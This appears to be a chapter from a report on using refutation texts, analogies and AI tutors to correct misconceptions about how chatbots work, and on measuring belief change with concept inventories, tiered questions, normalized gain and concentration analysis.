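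## Explanations that name the error, and how long their effect lasts

An interface label such as "written without a search" can be accurate and still leave a misconception uncorrected. Someone who thinks a chatbot consults a database may take the label to mean that it didn't search the web, which is consistent with that belief. A refutation text states the misconception, identifies it as false and explains the correct account, so it is harder to misread in this way. Educational psychologists have tested such texts in dozens of experiments, mostly with students and on science topics.

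### How a refutation text works

The usual explanation of why these texts work is the Knowledge Revision Components framework, which Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien proposed in 2014. *Do Reading Goals Make a Difference for Refutation Text Effectiveness?* lists its five principles. The reader stores the new information. Reading also automatically brings up related memories, including mistaken ones. The old and new ideas are then active together, so the reader can notice the conflict. The reader connects the new idea to other things they know. From then on, the two ideas compete whenever the subject comes up.

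The framework assumes that nothing in long-term memory is ever erased, so revising a belief means making the new idea stronger than the old one. Merely denying the old idea does little to strengthen the new one.

Experiments on reading, which test a simpler kind of updating, show why a causal explanation helps. Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak (2019), in *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, describe stories in which Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and then orders a cheeseburger. Readers tend to slow down when they reach the cheeseburger. They slow down less if the story has explained that Mary lacked vitamins and her doctor told her to eat meat than if it has only said that she now eats more meat. *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?* reports that one causal sentence was enough to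 remove the delay, although the old idea could still have been active without slowing readers down.

The same approach can be applied to the belief that a chatbot learns permanently from each correction. For a chatbot with no memory feature, a plain explanation might read:

> A chatbot can use what you told it earlier in a conversation because the software sends your earlier messages to the model again with each new one. A correction can therefore affect later answers in the same conversation, but a new conversation starts without those messages. The model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its answers, stay fixed while you chat.

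A refutational version changes only the opening:

> Many people think that a chatbot learns permanently from each correction they type, but it doesn't. The model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its answers, stay fixed while you chat. The software sends your earlier messages to the model again with each new one, so a correction can affect later answers in the same conversation. A new conversation starts without those messages.

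Both versions give the facts that contradict the belief and explain why the chatbot seemed to have learned. But a reader of the plain version could still conclude that the weights change after the chat ends. The refutational version rules this out in its second sentence. If the belief is part of a larger faulty model of how chatbots learn, comparing two diagrams may still work better than either text.

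*Do Reading Goals Make a Difference for Refutation Text Effectiveness?* tested a pair of texts that differed in this way. The 168 participants were German trainee teachers who believed that having a dominant left or right brain helps explain differences between learners. Those who read the refutation were more likely to give up the belief than those who read the plain text, though the texts were almost equally long. It made no difference whether the researchers had told them to imagine reading for a course or scrolling through social media for fun. Participants only imagined these situations, so the result may not hold for someone who glances at a pop-up.

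### The size of the effect

Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found similar average benefits from refutation texts, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g). *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found an advantage of 0.41 over other materials. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) covered 76 studies with 10,265 participants and found an advantage of 0.37 for accurate beliefs. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.37 puts the average reader of a refutation text ahead of about 64% of those who read a plain one.

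These averages may be slightly too high, because journals tend to publish successful experiments. When Schroeder and Kucera adjusted for studies that might be missing, their estimate fell to 0.28. The six comparisons from dissertations averaged 0.11, compared with 0.45 for journal articles. But Danielson and colleagues, who searched more widely for unpublished work, found little sign of this bias.

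For a designer, the range of effects matters more than the average. Danielson and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between −0.53 and 1.26. A negative value would mean that the plain text worked better, which would happen in about one setting in five if effects follow a bell curve. The researchers describe the benefit as consistent, but the wide range suggests that it is not.

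None of the 26 factors examined explained why the benefit varied, including the topic, the reader's education, the style of the text, the type of question and the delay before the test. Some factors may still matter, because many of the comparisons rested on few studies. Only four studies had people read outside a course and unsupervised, which is the setting most like a help page. One analysis put the average benefit in those four studies at 0.24, which was not statistically significant, and another put it at 0.58, which was significant.

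The results of individual experiments differ just as much. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, 161 students read either refutation texts or standard ones. Scores rose from 36.3% to 58.8% with the refutation texts and from 34.3% to 57.1% with the standard ones, so naming the errors added almost nothing. Yazbec and colleagues gave 157 students texts on subjects from genetics to gambling, and the style of the text had no direct effect on how much their answers improved.

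The choice of test can also determine whether an evaluator detects the benefit of a refutation. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, people who read refutations gave better explanations than people who read plain texts, but did no better on true/false questions.

Danielson and colleagues argue that correcting a misconception counts as conceptual change only if the reader has reorganised what they know. For example, a user could stop believing that their corrections change the model's weights and still not know why a new conversation starts from scratch.

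### After two weeks and after a month

In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, Mason and Geller tested whether the benefit lasts. Their 95 undergraduates judged six common misconceptions about science, read refutation texts on three and plain texts on the other three, then judged all six again immediately afterward and two weeks later.

| Text | Accepted the misconception before reading | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
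| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Plain | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Some of the old beliefs came back, but refutation kept most of its advantage. Students who found a text more surprising were more likely to change their minds, both immediately and two weeks later, whereas confusion made no detectable difference. This is what Posner and colleagues' idea of dissatisfaction would predict. But surprise may not have caused the change, because students who paid closer attention might have been both more surprised and more likely to learn.

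The results from teachers are less encouraging. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* (Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which refutation texts reduced working teachers' belief in myths about education. The effect was gone a month later, and the texts did not change the teachers' intention to use methods based on those myths.

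Ferrero and colleagues hoped for better results from 64 trainee teachers, whose opinions might be less fixed. The trainees believed the myths less after reading the refutations, but 30 days later their belief was nearly back to its original level, though still slightly lower than their belief in myths they had not read about. Their intention to use the doubtful methods fell and then partly recovered, but it changed in much the same way for the myths they had not read about, so the refutations had no demonstrable effect on it.

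The undergraduates may have done better because they were tested after two weeks instead of a month, or because they read about science, whereas the trainees read about their own future profession. Ferrero and colleagues suspect that the topic makes a difference, because an earlier study of trainee teachers found that a correction about the motion of projectiles still had an effect after two months.

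Schroeder and Kucera's figures look more encouraging. The average advantage was 0.39 on tests the same day, 0.38 after two days to a week, and 0.43 after eight days to a month. It was 0.56 after longer delays, but from only two comparisons. These figures also measure the gap between two groups, which can stay the same while both groups drift back to their old beliefs.

The finding about intentions is at least as worrying for AI explanations as the one about time. A law clerk might correctly reject the statement that chatbots look up cases in a database and still paste an unchecked citation into a brief. An evaluation that measures only the clerk's belief would count this as a success.

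### Why old ideas return

If memory keeps the old idea, as Kendeou and O'Brien assume, a correction lasts only if people keep recalling the new idea more readily than the old one. They read the correction once but may encounter the old idea every week. Ferrero and colleagues asked their trainees whether they had received other information about each myth during the experiment. In about a quarter of the answers, trainees reported information that contradicted the refutation. These trainees believed the myths more strongly at the end than those who had received information confirming it.

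Chatbot users are in a similar position. A user might read that the chatbot doesn't learn from corrections, then correct it the next morning and get the reply "Thanks, I'll remember that." The correction seems to work for the rest of the conversation. After a month of this, the user has had far more practice with the old belief, that the chatbot learns from corrections, than with the new one.

Old ideas can also persist in people who know the science well. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcárcel (2012), in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, asked 150 college students to judge statements as true or false as quickly as possible. Science and early intuition agree on some of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth," but conflict on others that use the same ideas, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun." Across ten topics, including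 astronomy, evolution and heat, students were slower and less accurate when science contradicted intuition.

Shtulman and Valcárcel concluded that learning science suppresses the earlier intuition rather than replacing it. If the intuition had gone, the students would have had nothing to overcome. The experiment didn't follow anyone from childhood, so it can't show that each student had once held the intuition. Everyday phrases such as "the sun rises" might also slow people down without expressing a belief. But these explanations fit some scientific subjects better than others, and the same pattern appeared in all ten subjects.

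Suppression limits what an AI explanation can achieve, because a user who has understood the target model may still fall back on the database idea when tired or in a hurry. The explanation hasn't necessarily failed if the user gives the right answer after a moment's thought. But many decisions about chatbots are quick, so a short reminder beside a citation could be more useful than a longer lesson on the welcome page.

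Research on computers suggests a similar split between what people believe and how they behave. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon's *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) reviewed experiments with experienced computer users. Besides being polite to computer tutors, as described earlier, people applied gender stereotypes to computers with recorded voices, rating a female-voiced one as a better teacher about love and relationships. They also did more work for a computer that had helped them than for a different one.

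If social cues trigger such habits without any thought, as Nass believed, a text refuting the belief that "computers have feelings" would not address the cause of the behaviour, because these users already denied that computers were people. A designer would have to change the cues, for instance by removing "I'll remember that" from the chatbot's replies.

People's tendency to treat a technology as if it were human may depend on how new it is. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer this way. Chatbots may still produce the effect, because they are less familiar than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. If the effect fades as people get used to chatbots, an evaluator could wrongly attribute the change to an explanation.

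People can also easily adopt a new belief while keeping an old one that contradicts it. Skopeliti, Kyriakopoulou and Androutsopoulou (2025), in *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning*, found that trainee teachers often agreed both that pupils should direct their own learning and with ideas that conflict with this. The researchers gave each of 160 trainees one of four texts. The text that combined refutation with an analogy reduced the contradictions most, but the trainees answered the final questionnaire straight after reading, so the study did not measure whether the improvement lasted.

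A good analogy connects the new idea to something familiar. In an earlier Greek study, researchers explained day and night to children by comparing the earth to gyros meat turning on a spit, with only one side facing the fire. For chatbot memory, a designer could describe an assistant who forgets everything after each reply and rereads the whole conversation before writing the next one. This analogy would need testing too, because a human assistant who rereads something often enough will start to remember it.

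### Teaching people about AI

Few experiments have applied these methods to beliefs about AI. *Leveraging Conceptual Change regarding Artificial Intelligence in Computer Science Education* (Kreinsen, Rabe and colleagues, 2024) describes a lesson with 76 German students in the 10th and 11th grades, divided into an experimental group and a control group. The experimental group worked with a conceptual change text, which closely resembles a refutation text but typically begins with a question, so that readers commit to a prediction before they learn why the common answer is wrong.

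Students who were given the text agreed more strongly afterwards with the conception it presented. Kreinsen and colleagues call such texts promising but say the validity of their results needs critical discussion. Agreement is a weak measure of understanding, since students can agree with a sentence because they recognise it. It also doesn't show whether they have given up the old idea, because people can agree with both.

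Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, instead had students train a language model themselves. Their browser tool runs a very small model on an ordinary laptop. Students choose the training text, such as Shakespeare or children's stories, and watch the output change within minutes from random characters to something like sentences.

The 162 participants were taking a compulsory introductory computing course at a Finnish university, and the course hadn't yet covered machine learning. Before and after a homework task with the tool, they explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Mentions of misconceptions, such as that the errors came from a failed web search or a bad translation from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to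 38%.

This is a large shift for one homework task, and it happened without a text that named the errors. But there was no comparison group, so the students might have improved just as much after reading a page about language models, or after talking to each other during the week. They also answered the same questions twice, the second time right after an exercise that made them think about training data. Without a later test, it is impossible to tell whether they had given up the web-search idea or had only left it out of their answers.

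The new explanations may also be less accurate than they look. Students often wrote that the model had too little training data or was trained too briefly. This explains well why a tiny model trained on a laptop produces nonsense, but it is a poor explanation of why a commercial chatbot invents a court case, since such chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text. Some students may have replaced one misconception with another from the earlier list, the belief that enough data will make any system work well. Asking them about a commercial chatbot trained on ten times as much text could have revealed this.

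### Adding a guard against a likely misreading

A refutation text corrects a misconception people already hold, but an AI explanation can also create a new one. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing an explanation with a second one that covers what readers are likely to infer wrongly from the first.

In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation shows that the prediction would change if the patient had slightly lower blood pressure and exercised more often. Shown alone, it could also mislead the patient, by suggesting that blood pressure and exercise matter most. When the patient sees both,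 each explanation provides information that the other leaves out.

Designers could instead add a disclaimer, such as a note that the ranking applies only to this patient. Xuan and colleagues point out that an explanation leaves out far too much for a designer to list it all. A disclaimer also warns users against a wrong conclusion without giving them a better one.

The second explanation should add something new, differ in its level of detail where useful, avoid repetition and still share enough with the first for users to connect them. The researchers express part of this as a formula for the information that explanation $Y$ adds to explanation $X$:

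$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount it shares with the first. If the second explanation contains 10 units and shares 3 with the first, it adds 7. The best pair doesn't have the highest possible score, because two explanations with nothing in common would be hard to combine.

The formula measures how much information is new, but not whether that information addresses the misreading. All 7 units could concern the patient's age and leave the mistake about cholesterol uncorrected. Xuan and colleagues expect designers to identify the likely misreading first, so the method depends on that step. They left user tests for later work.

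Unlike a refutation text, a complementary explanation supplies correct information without identifying any error. The patient has to notice that the counterfactual conflicts with their conclusion about cholesterol. The credit-card study described at the start suggests that people may not notice unless the interface points out what the first explanation can't support.

The two methods are easy to combine and don't require a second chart. Under the shaded question about the Australian prime minister, the interface could add two sentences: "The dark words are not search terms. The chatbot wrote this answer from patterns it learned in training, and these words affected the result most." The first names a likely misreading, and the second gives an explanation to replace it.

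### Arguing with an AI tutor

A fixed text gives everyone the same argument, whatever their reasons for believing the myth. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) tested whether a conversation works better. They recruited 375 adults who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, and had each person explain why they believed the myth they held most strongly.

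One group then discussed the myth with a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been given their reasons and replied to them over three rounds. A second group read a textbook-style passage on the myth, and a third talked to the chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The table gives average belief in the myth, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the people who completed every stage.

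| Group | Before | Immediately after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The conversation reduced belief in the myth more than the passage did, both immediately and after ten days. After two months, the adjusted difference was about 8 points and no longer statistically reliable, so it is unclear whether any advantage remained. Both groups still believed the myth less than people who had talked about something else.

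In the third group, belief fell by 14 points in two months although nobody had tried to correct it. The researchers had picked each person's strongest belief, and extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people answer again. Without this group for comparison, an evaluator would have credited the conversation with a fall of 34 points, when about 20 is more realistic.

The experiment doesn't show that conversation works better than a good refutation text, because the passage it used addressed the myth only indirectly. Unlike the passage, the tutor responded to participants' personal reasons, asked for replies and stated the counterarguments openly, and any of these differences could have helped.

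The correction also didn't carry over to the other myths on the questionnaire, since belief in those changed about equally in all three groups. If beliefs about AI change in the same way, a tutor may persuade someone that chatbots don't use a database without changing their belief that programmers wrote the chatbots' rules.

Confidence was a poor guide to learning. People who discussed the myth rated their confidence in their understanding of the topic at 76 out of 100, compared with 63 for people who read the passage. But people who chatted about an unrelated topic, cats and dogs, rated their confidence in understanding that topic at 80. Their confidence was probably justified, but a company that measured only how well people felt they understood a topic could not separate the effect of a correction from that of a pleasant conversation.

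These myths were about psychology. When a chatbot corrects myths about chatbots, someone who thinks it reads from a reliable database has a good reason to accept whatever it says, including that it has no database. They might then change their answer on a test but trust the chatbot as much as before. The chatbot would also need accurate facts about the product's current features, which it may not have unless the company supplies them.

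### Whether stating a myth spreads it

Designers may hesitate to print a false statement in a help page because people could remember the statement and forget that it was false. Someone who had never thought about chatbot memory might even learn the myth from the correction. When a correction strengthens the belief it targets, psychologists call this a backfire effect. According to Danielson and colleagues, a correction might also backfire if it contains too many counterarguments or threatens values that matter to the reader.

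Danielson and colleagues' meta-analysis found no evidence of widespread backfire. Refutation texts reduced inaccurate beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with plain texts, and earlier reviewers had also concluded that backfire effects are rare and small. If learning about an unfamiliar myth did serious harm, refutation should have worked less well in studies that included people who already had the facts right. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between those studies and studies that excluded such people.

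Average results can still hide harm to a few readers. They also come mainly from experiments in which people read the whole text, but a user who skims a help page may see only "Many people think that a chatbot learns permanently" before closing it. Putting the denial in the same sentence would reduce this risk: "A chatbot doesn't learn permanently from your corrections, although many people think it does."

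Pre-tests may make refutations look more effective than they are in ordinary use. Part of a refutation's purpose is to bring the old idea to mind, and a pre-test question about the myth does this first. Danielson and colleagues describe an experiment by Jin and others in which only some participants took a pre-test. Those who took it had an advantage, but refutations worked better than plain text even without it. A company's users won't normally take a quiz before reading a help page, so the results without a pre-test are more relevant.

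The decision also depends on how common the myth is. Many US adults in Mishra's survey believed the database myth, so refuting it would help many readers. Few thought that a human writes each answer, so refuting that would introduce most readers to an idea they had never considered. The company could save refutations of rarer myths for people who seem to need them. For example, when someone types "remember this spelling for next time" into a chatbot with no memory feature, the interface could explain that the spelling correction will last only until the conversation ends.

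## How to measure whether an idea has changed

A user who has read that a chatbot doesn't learn from corrections can usually repeat the sentence a minute later, but may still believe that it does learn from them. To test whether the belief has changed, an evaluator needs questions that the user would get wrong if they still held the old idea, and a scoring method that shows which answers reflect the old idea. Physics educators have worked on both problems since the 1980s, and most of the methods below come from them.

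### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator should start by finding out what users already believe. Before writing a test, they can ask people who haven't seen the explanation to predict what the system will do and to explain their predictions. The exact wording of the replies is useful for writing the test's wrong answers, because a wrong answer that an engineer made up may appeal to nobody.

The next step is to work out what each idea predicts and keep only the situations where the predictions differ. If someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France, a database and a text generator should both produce "Paris", so the question can't distinguish the two ideas. Suppose the user switches off web search, asks for the birth date of a little-known politician, and asks again in nine new conversations. A database would give the same date ten times, while a text generator could give several different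 dates.

Participants answer these questions before the explanation, immediately afterwards and some weeks later, because old ideas often return. The questions should cover more than one product, since people can correct an idea in one setting and keep it in another. They should also change slightly each time, so nobody can succeed by remembering their last answer.

Random assignment to three groups makes the results much easier to interpret. One group gets the explanation, one gets nothing, and one gets an empty explanation, such as "The chatbot used advanced AI to analyse your question and find the best response." The empty explanation should look like the real one and take as long to read, but say nothing about how the system works. If people who read the empty explanation improve as much as those who read the real one, the content made no difference. The group with no explanation shows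 how much people improve just by taking the test twice. Half of each group could skip the pre-test, since it can bring a misconception to mind, but the study would then need more participants.

### Concept inventories

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers match known misconceptions. The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory of 1992, which offers five answers to each question about force and motion. Developers usually choose the core concepts with experts, then interview students and base the wrong answers on their responses (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016, *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*).

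Wrong answers that match a common misconception can be so attractive that someone who firmly holds it scores lower than someone who guesses, as Hake points out in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998), a survey of physics courses. Guessing earns about 20% on the Force Concept Inventory, but a student who consistently reasons in a non-Newtonian way may score less. A score well below chance is therefore good evidence of a misconception, while a score near chance is ambiguous.

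Several inventories now cover AI. Zhang, Perry and Lee developed one for middle schools in *Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory*. Marx and Bergner describe a German one in *Vorstellung eines Concept Inventory zum maschinellen Lernen (CIML)*. The developers took its concepts and misconceptions from earlier research and interviews with seven students. They removed unsuitable wrong answers after trials with over 100 students, had 38 AI experts complete the questionnaire, and tested a revised version on 231 tenth-graders. Having experts take the test is a sensible precaution because astronomers did badly on the children's questions about the earth.

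Mannila, Henry and colleagues (2026) present a first draft of a concept inventory for adults in *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)*. Like the German team, they based its wrong answers on data about what people believe. A company would still have to add questions about its own product's features, such as memory and web search.

### Asking for a reason and a confidence rating

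A correct prediction can come from a mistaken idea, and a wrong one can be a guess. Tiered questions help to separate these cases. The first tier asks for a prediction, the second for a reason and the third for how sure the person is. For the politician's birth date, the first tier could ask whether the date might change between conversations, and the second could offer these reasons:

| Reason | Idea behind it | Could the date change? |
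| --- | --- | --- |
| It composes a likely date afresh each time | Target model | Yes |
| It reads the date from a stored record | The chatbot is a database | No |
| It follows rules that programmers wrote for such questions | Programmed behaviour | No |
| Other users keep teaching it new dates | Continuous learning | Yes |

A user who expects the date to change because other people keep teaching the chatbot would pass a test that had only the first tier, but the second tier exposes the misconception. The second tier also makes lucky guesses rarer, since a person guessing at random has a one in two chance of predicting correctly but only a one in eight chance of getting both tiers right.

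The third tier helps distinguish a misconception from ignorance. Someone who chooses the stored record and is sure of it probably has a misconception, while someone who chooses it but says they guessed may only lack information, which a sentence or two could supply. A correct answer from someone who admits to guessing shouldn't count as understanding.

Confidence ratings need care, because any cut-off between "sure" and "unsure" is arbitrary and some people are sure of everything. It helps to check whether a user gives the same explanation in different situations. A user who guesses in five different situations that there is a stored record has the idea that the system works like a database, whatever confidence they report.

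Tiers make a test longer, but not everyone has to answer every question. *Using Concentration Analysis on Preliminary Fluids Conceptual Evaluation Data* gave each of 290 students a random eight of 59 two-tier questions, so each question received between 35 and 45 answers. Forty answers are enough to find a wrong answer that most people choose, but the margin of error on a percentage is about 15 points either way.

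### Normalized gain and its faults

The usual way to summarise improvement on a concept inventory is normalized gain:

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{\text{maximum} - \text{pre}}$$

A class whose average score rises from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement, so its gain is 0.5. Hake collected results from 62 physics courses with 6,542 students. The 14 traditional courses had an average gain of 0.23, and the 48 courses that got students to work actively and gave them immediate feedback averaged 0.48. He called gains below 0.3 low and those above 0.7 high, and no course had a high gain.

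Hake preferred normalized gain because it let him compare classes that started at different levels. In his data, the correlation between a course's gain and its pre-test score was only 0.02. But Nissen and colleagues analysed results from 4,551 students in 89 courses in several sciences and found that normalized gain favoured groups with high pre-test scores. For example, a group that rises from 20% to 40% has a gain of 0.25, while one that rises from 60% to 80% has a gain of 0.5. In a test of an AI explanation, this bias could make experienced users appear to have benefited most when everyone had learned the same amount.

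Nissen and colleagues compared normalized gain with Cohen's *d*, which divides the improvement by the spread of people's scores. Cohen's *d* also has problems, such as exaggerating effects in small samples. *Why normalized gain should continue to be used* (Coletta and Steinert, 2020) and *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used* (Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues, 2024) defend the older measure. *Beyond Normalized Gain* (Christman, Miller and Stewart, 2024) proposes reporting the range of outcomes for students with different levels of preparation, which is more informative.

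The measure can give extreme or undefined values for individuals. A user who drops from 95% to 75% has a gain of −4, and the gain of one who starts with a perfect score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. In a four-question test described in *Introduction of interactive learning into French university physics classrooms* (2013), the researchers had to exclude 71 of 182 students for this reason. Short tests are common in studies of AI explanations, so calculating the gain from the group's averages is safer.

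Those averages should include only people who took both tests. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, warns that the gain otherwise rises when weak students drop out. Users who find an explanation confusing may well drop out of the study too.

Normalized gain also hides people who get worse. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015) separates the share of wrong answers that become right, $G$, from the share of right answers that become wrong, $L$. If $p$ is the proportion correct at the start, then

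$$g = G - L\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 users answer a question correctly before an explanation and 50 do so afterwards, a gain of 0.375. That same gain could mean that 30 people learned the answer and nobody lost it, or that 38 learned it while 8 of the 20 who had been right switched to a wrong answer. In the second case, the explanation may have misled two in five of the users who started with the right answer.

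### Two explanations with the same gain

The formula also counts only right answers, so it treats all wrong answers as equal. This fault matters most for conceptual change. For example, 100 users might choose among the four reasons for the changing birth date, and the company might test two explanations on similar groups.

| | Composes afresh (correct) | Stored record | Programmers' rules | Other users | Gain | Concentration of wrong answers |
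| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 | | 0.46 |
| After explanation A | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| After explanation B | 50 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 0.375 | 0.00 |

Explanations A and B both have a gain of 30/80, or 0.375. But four in five of the errors that remain after A reflect the database idea, while those that remain after B are spread almost evenly.

The last column uses a measure from Bao and Redish (2001), in *Concentration analysis*. It is 0 when people spread evenly over the wrong answers and 1 when they all choose the same one:

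$$\Gamma = \frac{\sqrt{m-1}}{\sqrt{m-1}-1}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\sum n_i^2}}{N-S} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{m-1}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of options, $N$ the number of people, $S$ the number who answered correctly, and $n_i$ the number who chose each wrong option. Before the explanation, $\sqrt{60^2+10^2+10^2}$ is 61.6. Dividing by 80, the number of people who were wrong, gives 0.771. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.577, and multiplying by 2.366 gives 0.457. The same steps give 0.556 after A and 0.0005 after B.

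It is too early to conclude that B worked better. We can roughly estimate how many people were guessing if we assume that guessers choose evenly among the answers and that only they choose the two less popular wrong ones. Before the explanation, about 10 people knew the answer, 50 held the database idea and 40 were guessing. After A, about 45 knew the answer, 35 held the database idea and 20 were guessing. After B, only about 33 knew the answer, almost nobody held the database idea and 67 were guessing.

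On these assumptions, A taught more people the correct account but mostly did not shift those who had a misconception. B removed the misconception but often did not replace it with the correct account. The company could follow B with more information (enrichment), but users who have read A still need something that challenges the database idea. Confidence ratings would test the calculation. If it is right, most people who choose wrong answers after B should say they are unsure.

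PhysPort's *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* tells teachers that comparing two scores cancels out inflation from guessing, but this works only if people guess about as often on both tests. In the example, lucky guesses account for about 10 correct answers before the explanation, 5 after explanation A and 17 after explanation B.

Something similar to explanation A happened in real physics classes. Bao and Redish analysed the Force Concept Inventory answers of 778 students at the University of Maryland. On one question, two wrong answers reflected the belief that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. One of these also included the normal force, the push from the surface under the object. In traditional classes, correct answers rose from 24% to 49%. The share of students choosing the wrong answer without the normal force fell from 27% to 8%, but the share choosing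 the one with it fell only from 42% to 38%. The concentration of wrong answers rose from 0.29 to 0.55.

Many of these students had apparently learned about the normal force and fitted it into their old theory. In classes that used tutorials designed around students' difficulties, 70% ended up with the correct answer and only 20% with the better-informed wrong one.

The concentration measure would give the same figure if everyone had moved from the database idea to a new misconception, so an evaluator should always report the counts as well. It is also unreliable when few people are wrong. If only one person is wrong, the concentration is automatically 1. Bao and Redish recommend at least five answer options, so that someone who guesses is less likely to choose a known misconception.

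The measure describes how a group answered one question, so it doesn't show what any one person thinks. In *Model analysis*, Bao and Redish (2006) note that students can hold alternative ideas at the same time and use them in different contexts. Counting how often each user falls back on the database idea across the whole test is therefore also useful.

### Scoring the distance between the user's model and the system

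Multiple-choice questions only detect the misconceptions that the evaluator thought to include. In mental-model analysis, the user builds or draws a model of the system, and the evaluator scores how far it differs from the actual system. Schrills and Franke (2020) propose a version of this method for AI in *How to Answer Why*. They argue that counting correct predictions isn't enough, because the count doesn't identify the error that caused the wrong predictions.

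They distinguish three kinds of mismatch. A user may leave out something the system uses, include something irrelevant, or connect the right things in the wrong way. In their example of an AI system that diagnoses diabetes, a user might not know that the system considers the time of day, which matters because meals affect blood sugar. Another might wrongly assume that the system judges blood glucose differently for people who already have the disease.

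To test this, the researcher would build a mock system with known rules and show people patients' details along with its diagnoses. Participants would reconstruct the rules from lists. Each rule has a condition for when it applies, a second condition to check, and an effect. For example, if blood glucose is above a certain level and the patient is tired, a diagnosis of diabetes becomes more likely. The score depends on how many elements and connections match the real rules. Schrills and Franke reported no data. People may also recognise rules on a list that they could not have suggested themselves.

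A total score can also rise while a misconception remains, as Chi found when she counted students' correct beliefs about blood. Suppose a user's diagram of a chatbot has three correct parts and one incorrect part, a database that supplies the answers. A long explanation adds two more correct parts. The share of correct parts rises from 75% to 83%, but the database is still in the diagram. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which incorrect connection has to disappear, and report separately whether it did.

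Researchers can also score predictions by how wrong they are. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues tried this in *Loss in Value* with 69 people who predicted the moves of an AI agent in an extended version of tic-tac-toe. The agent gives every possible move a value. The loss is the difference in value between the move the agent chose and the move the user predicted, so the loss is small when the two moves have nearly the same value.

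Each participant saw one of two versions of the agent's explanations, one of which listed the agent's top five options for its previous move. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a noticeable difference between the versions on only one of 17 predictions, while graded scoring showed differences on six. The list was still a good guide for three of those six. On the other three, the game had changed and the list was no longer a good guide, but people who had seen it often chose from it anyway.

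The graded scores showed where the problem was, but the researchers needed participants' comments to understand it. A small loss doesn't prove that the user has a good mental model, because people could do well on some moves by copying from the list.

### A workshop on machine learning

Marx and colleagues made the fullest attempt to measure conceptual change about AI with a concept inventory. They gave 83 German ninth-graders the CIML before and after a three-hour workshop in which the students pretended to develop an app for a museum. The students photographed 3D-printed figurines, used the photos to train an image classifier in Teachable Machine, a browser tool, and tested it on pictures with different backgrounds and camera angles. They then improved their data, retrained the classifier and tried it in a simulated app. The workshop ended with a short lesson on decision trees, a simple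 model whose workings students can follow.

The average score rose from 26.41 to 31.04, a normalized gain of 0.188. The paper gives the formula with a maximum of 100, which would make the gain 0.06. The reported gain fits a maximum of 51, which is the number of test items and the highest score any student achieved. How successful the workshop looks depends on the measure. Hake's bands make 0.188 a low gain, but Cohen's *d*, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, is about 0.73, which is close to a large effect by the usual rule of thumb.

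The pre-test average is close to what guessing would produce. The inventory has 14 questions, covering seven concepts in two contexts: unlocking a phone by face recognition and generating text with ChatGPT. In 12 of them, students mark several statements true or false, and the other two are ordinary multiple choice. A student who guessed throughout would score about 25. Scores varied more than pure guessing would explain, so some students clearly had ideas about the subject. But an average near chance could come from widespread guessing or a mixture of knowledge and misconceptions. Without confidence ratings, it is hard to tell how many students had an idea to change.

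Another difficulty is that the format would make students appear to have learned even if they had only become more suspicious of statements about AI. Each of the 12 true-or-false questions contains only one true statement, so about 37 of the 49 statements are false. A student who marked every statement false would score at least 37, well above the average after the workshop.

Suspicion can't easily explain the whole improvement, because students improved mostly on the topics the workshop had covered. Their answers about how developers evaluate a model, and about the separation of training from use, improved in both contexts, by between 0.28 and 0.38. Their answers about who selects the data improved only for text generation, by 0.52. Students also became less likely to think that a system keeps learning after its release.

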